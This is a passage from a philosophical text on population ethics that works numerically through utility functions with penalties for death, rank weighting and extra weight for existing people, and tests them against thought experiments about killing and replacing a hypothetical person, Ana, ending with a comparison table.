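With a charge above 24, the history in which Ana dies at 30 scores lower than the one in which her parents never have her. But then it would also have been better not to create anyone who lives thirty equally good years and dies of an unpreventable illness.

The charge avoids the repugnant conclusion. With a charge of 10 units per life, the world of a million people at 100 scores 90 million, while the world of 100 million people at 3 scores −700 million. But the charge leads to the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. A wretched life worth −30 scores −40 after the charge. A happy child who dies at ten has 8 units and scores −2, so creating twenty-one such children scores −42. The function therefore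 ranks creating the one wretched person above creating the twenty-one happy children.

*Population Ethics* describes a way to soften this result. On a critical-range theory, adding a person whose welfare falls within a certain range produces a world that is not comparable with the original, meaning that it is neither better, worse, nor equally good. To apply this to Ana, we can try every charge from 0 to 10 and call one history better only if it scores higher at every charge. Replacing her with a 45-unit life gains 5 units with no charge but loses 5 with a charge of 10, so the replacement is neither better nor worse than letting her live. The theory therefore no longer supports killing her as an improvement to the world, but it doesn't count the replacement as a loss either. A 60-unit replacement is still better at every charge in the range.

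The deduction must also apply once per person rather than once per year of life. If we deducted 0.1 units for every year, someone whose years are worth 0.05 units each, and who is glad to have them, would contribute −0.05 a year, and the function would score their death as an improvement. A single deduction avoids this because nothing that happens after a person's birth can undo it.

This function can account for people who would rather never have been born but do not want to die. Suppose someone's whole life will contain 8 units, of which 5 are still to come. With a charge of 10 for creating them, their life scores −2, whereas never creating them would have scored 0. Their death now would lower the score by another 5, to −7. The function can therefore rank never existing above their life as a whole while counting every remaining year in favour of continuing to live.

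Discounting would make the date of a death matter. At 3 per cent a year, a penalty of 10 fifty years from now counts as only 2.3 today, so killing Ana at 30 would add 7.7 units more in penalties than letting her die at 80. But the same discount would reduce the fifty years she loses from 40 units to about 20.6. Killing her would then be worse by a total of 28.3 units, compared with 40 when there is no penalty and no discounting.

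### The charge of counting the loss twice

Defenders of the plain sum can object that any extra term for death counts a loss twice, since the lifetime totals already include the victim's loss and everyone else's fear and grief.

They can test the objection on emulations, which are computer copies of human minds. Suppose someone can erase an emulation without warning or sensation and create another, fully developed one at will. Ana is an emulation with 40 units ahead of her, and her replacement would also have 40. The plain sum is 64 whether or not she is replaced. With the penalty of 10, the score is 54 without the swap and 44 with it. Leaving aside the practical risks of a swap, someone who accepts the plain sum will ask what the missing 10 units stand for.

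A fixed deduction for death can be sensible in a utility function that does not otherwise count lost years. In a simple economic model of life insurance, people who survive and spend *x* have a utility of *x*^*α*, with *α* between 0 and 1. If they die, their utility is (*x* + *V*)^*α* − *K*, where *x* is now the money they leave, *V* is the insurance payment, and *K* is a constant. If *α* is one half, spending 100 gives a utility of 10, and leaving a total of 100 gives 10 − *K*. Without *K*, people would be indifferent between spending the money alive and leaving the same amount behind, so they would have no reason to pay for their own safety. *K* represents whatever else they lose by dying. Anyone who deducted both *K* and Ana's 40 units would count that loss twice.

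The penalty of 10 does not count any pleasure twice. It could express the view that fewer but longer lives are better than more but shorter ones, which someone might hold about emulations as well as people. But the derivation gives the objectors a strong argument that the penalty cannot measure a further harm to Ana, since it adds nothing to the case against killing her without replacing her.

### A penalty for every year of being dead

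One proposed alternative is to give the function a permanent record of everyone who has ever lived, and to deduct a small amount, *c*, for each later year in which any of them is dead:

*score = sum of W − c × total years people spend dead*

If the penalty *c* is one unit for each year a person is dead, killing Ana at 30 instead of letting her die at 80 adds only 50 units. The penalty is attractive because death lasts a very long time. If the universe lasted for 10^100 years, a single death would seem to add about 10^100 units, which looks like an enormous reason to keep people alive. But Ana is mortal, so creating her already adds about 10^100 units, because she will be dead for nearly all of that time whether she dies at 30 or 80.

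Smaller numbers make the flaw easier to see. Suppose *c* is 0.01 a year and the function covers the 10,000 years after the date Ana would have died at 80. If she lives to 80, the penalty is 100, so her happy life scores 64 − 100 = −36, and the function implies that it would have been better never to create her. If someone kills her at 30, she spends 10,050 years dead and her life scores 24 − 100.5 = −76.5. The killing lowers her score by 40.5 units, only half a unit more than in the plain sum.

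Raising *c* doesn't help. *c* would have to be 0.2 a year to add 10 units to the case against killing Ana, and the penalty for creating her would then be 2,000. The function blocks her replacement mainly because it penalizes creating anyone.

This problem comes from people not yet born, because we can avoid the penalty for them by not having them. The penalty for the billions of people who have already died is the same whatever we do now, so it cannot change how our options rank.

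The proposal works better if people can avoid death. If Ana could live for ever at a good level, killing her would incur a long penalty that letting her live would avoid. The proposal also ranks reviving the dead above creating new people, as do some people who hope for revival technology. Reviving Ana at 30 for her missing fifty years would add 40.5 units, while creating someone else to live those years would score 40 − 100 = −60. Neither advantage applies if everyone dies and stays dead.

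A more general version takes total welfare and deducts the amount by which each person is below the highest level they have reached. Suppose someone at 50 falls to 25 when we create another person at 25. Total welfare remains 50, but the shortfall of 25 reduces the score to 25, so the function protects existing people from losses that make room for new ones. It also penalises death, as long as we treat the dead as having zero welfare rather than no welfare level.

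But comparing people with their peak makes some good experiences count as harms. Suppose Ana's welfare is 1.0 in the year she is 20 and 0.8 in every other year. The better year adds 0.2 to her total, but she then falls 0.2 short of her peak in each of the fifty-nine years until she reaches 80, for a total deduction of 11.8. The function therefore implies that an ordinary year at 20 would have been better for her, even without counting the years after her death.

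### Rewarding the happiness of the dead

We could instead try to offset the yearly penalty with a yearly credit for the happiness a dead person once had, but it is hard to decide how large the credit should be. If every happy life received the same credit, however short, we could collect more credit by creating people who live very briefly. If the credit were proportional to lifetime welfare, then over a long enough future each life's score would be roughly its *W* multiplied by the same large number, so the ranking would match that of the plain sum.

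A third option makes the credit grow faster than the length of a life. In its simplest form, we multiply each person's lifetime welfare by the number of years they live:

*score = sum of (W × years lived)*

One eighty-year life at 0.8 units a year then scores 64 × 80 = 5,120, while two forty-year lives score only 2,560 in total. If Ana is killed and replaced by a 45-unit life, which lasts a little over 56 years at the same rate, the total is 720 + 2,531 = 3,251, so the killing makes things much worse. But a 60-unit replacement lasts 75 years and raises the total to 5,220, which is more than the 5,120 for one eighty-year life.

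This function gives strange results for longer lives. Suppose a treatment can add a total of 100 years to the lives of two people who would otherwise each live to 80. If they share the years equally, both live to 130 and the score is 27,040. If one of them gets all 100 years, the score is 31,040, so the function ranks this option higher, although neither person has a better claim to the treatment.

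The function also gives the wrong answer for people who have suffered. Someone who has lived forty years at −0.5 units a year has a lifetime welfare of −20, which the function multiplies by forty to give −800. Ten more years at 0.2 units would raise their welfare to −18, but multiplying by fifty gives −900. The function therefore ranks their death above ten more years that they would be glad to have.

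### Weighting lives by their rank

Another option is to rank everyone who ever lives from worst off to best off and give each successive life less weight. The worst-off person's welfare counts in full, the next person's is multiplied by a number *γ* between 0 and 1, the next person's by *γ*², and so on. If *γ* is 1, the result is the plain sum of everyone's welfare.

Suppose Ana and Bea are the only people who could ever live, and *γ* is 0.8. If Ana lives to 80, the score is 64. If Ana is killed and Bea replaces her, Ana's 24 units come first and the score is 24 + 0.8 × 45 = 60, so the killing makes the outcome worse. If Bea's life would instead contain 60 units, the score is 72, and the killing makes the outcome better. Killing someone without replacing them never raises the score unless the rest of their life would be bad, because the dead stay in the ranking with whatever welfare they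 had.

The drawback appears once other people exist. In a world of ten people at 64 units each, the score is about 286. Adding a happy person at 45 pushes everyone else one place down the ranking and lowers the score to about 274. If a very large population lived at 64 units each, creating anyone with less than 64 would be bad. Whether a couple should have a child could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant to their decision.

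### Giving existing people extra weight

We could keep the yearly penalty but apply it only to people who already exist when someone makes a choice. Creating Ana would then incur no penalty, since she does not exist yet, but killing her still would.

But suppose someone plans a factory that will create happy people and painlessly kill them soon afterwards. None of these people exist yet, so the function doesn't penalise the plan. Once the factory is running, the function penalises killing the people inside it, but not killing those it will create tomorrow. Similarly, if a poison will painlessly shorten the lives of people not yet conceived, the years they lose reduce *W*, but the function adds no penalty for their earlier deaths.

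The extra weight on existing people's welfare, which can block Ana's replacement without any penalty for death, also depends on the date. If *m* is the weight and *t* is the time of the choice, the formula is:

*score at t = m × future welfare of people who exist at t + future welfare of everyone else*

Suppose *m* is 2. Before Ana exists, a plan to create her and replace her with Bea at 30 scores 24 + 45 = 69, and a plan to create her and let her live to 80 scores 64. Once she is 30, killing her scores −35, as before. People who follow this function would therefore approve the killing before Ana exists but refuse to carry it out once she was 30. Before her birth, they would have a reason to build a machine that would kill her at 30 and that they could not switch off.

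A killer can also get around the weight by acting in two steps. First, he creates Bea with a life worth only 1 unit, without affecting anybody else. This adds 1 to the score, so the function allows it. Bea now exists, so her welfare counts double, like Ana's. If he then kills Ana and uses her resources to give Bea another 45 units, the result is −80 + 90 = 10, so the function favors a replacement that it rules out when done in one step. Defenders can reply that we should judge both steps together from before Bea exists, which gives −80 + 46 = −34. But they have to explain why Bea's welfare should count for less than Ana's once both exist.

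### Six tests

The table gives each function's results in six cases. The penalty per death is 10, the yearly penalty is 0.01 over the same long period as before, *γ* is 0.8, and existing people count double. In the column for short lives, a function passes if it ranks one eighty-year life above eight ten-year lives, all at 0.8 units a year. The column for suffering uses the dying patient Diego, who has had fifty years with a total of 40 units, wants nothing more from life, and faces one further year at −0.5. A function passes if it scores his immediate death higher than his living that year.

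| Function | Unnoticed killing of Ana | Replacement by 45 or 60 units | Short happy lives | Ending suffering | Wish to live removed first | Endless future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Loses 40 | Allows both | Tie | Passes | No change | Finite score |
| Thwarted desires | Loses 46 | Blocks 45 only | Passes if the children die with plans | Passes | Loss falls to 40 | Finite score |
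| Penalty per death | Loses 40 | Blocks 45 only | Passes | Passes | No change | Finite score |
| Penalty per year dead | Loses 40.5 | Blocks both | Passes | Passes | No change | Each new life costs an infinite amount |
| Welfare × years lived | Loses 4,400 on its own scale | Blocks 45 only | Passes | Fails | No change | Finite score |
| Weight by rank | Loses 40 | Blocks 45 only | Passes | Passes | No change | Finite score |
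| Double weight on existing people | Loses 80 | Blocks both in one step | Tie | Passes | No change | Finite score |

Every function, including the plain sum, assigns a serious loss to the unnoticed killing, so this test gives no reason to add a term for death. The functions give different results on the replacement test, but a function can pass it by giving less value to new people, without assigning any further harm to Ana's death.

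The test for short lives has a similar weakness. The penalty per death passes because it scores the eight short lives at 64 − 80 = −16 and the long one at 54. But it gives a negative score even to the life of one child who has ten happy years when nobody else could have lived instead. A function that depends only on welfare and the number of deaths also gives the same score to two families whose conduct is morally different. Parents who plan to kill each child painlessly before its teens, because they enjoy babies and find teenagers tiresome, are doing something terrible, while parents who know that an incurable illness will end their child's happy life at ten are not.

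Diego's case does little to separate most of the functions. He will die within a year either way, so a fixed penalty cancels out, and the yearly penalty makes dying now only 0.01 worse. But if welfare is multiplied by years lived, his score is higher if he suffers for another year (39.5 × 51 = 2,014.5) than if he dies at once (40 × 50 = 2,000), because the extra year increases the weight on all his earlier good years.

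The last column shows whether Ana's life still gets a finite score if time never ends. Discounting could keep the total yearly penalty finite. At 3 per cent a year, an endless yearly penalty of 0.01 is worth 0.01 ÷ 0.03, or about a third of a unit at the time of death, so it is equivalent to a small one-off penalty. If the future contains infinitely many people, the total may be infinite whether Ana lives or dies, even under the plain sum. We can still compare two such futures by adding up the differences for each person, as long as the futures contain the same people and differ for only finitely many of them. If Ana's death changes nothing for anyone else, the difference is still 40.
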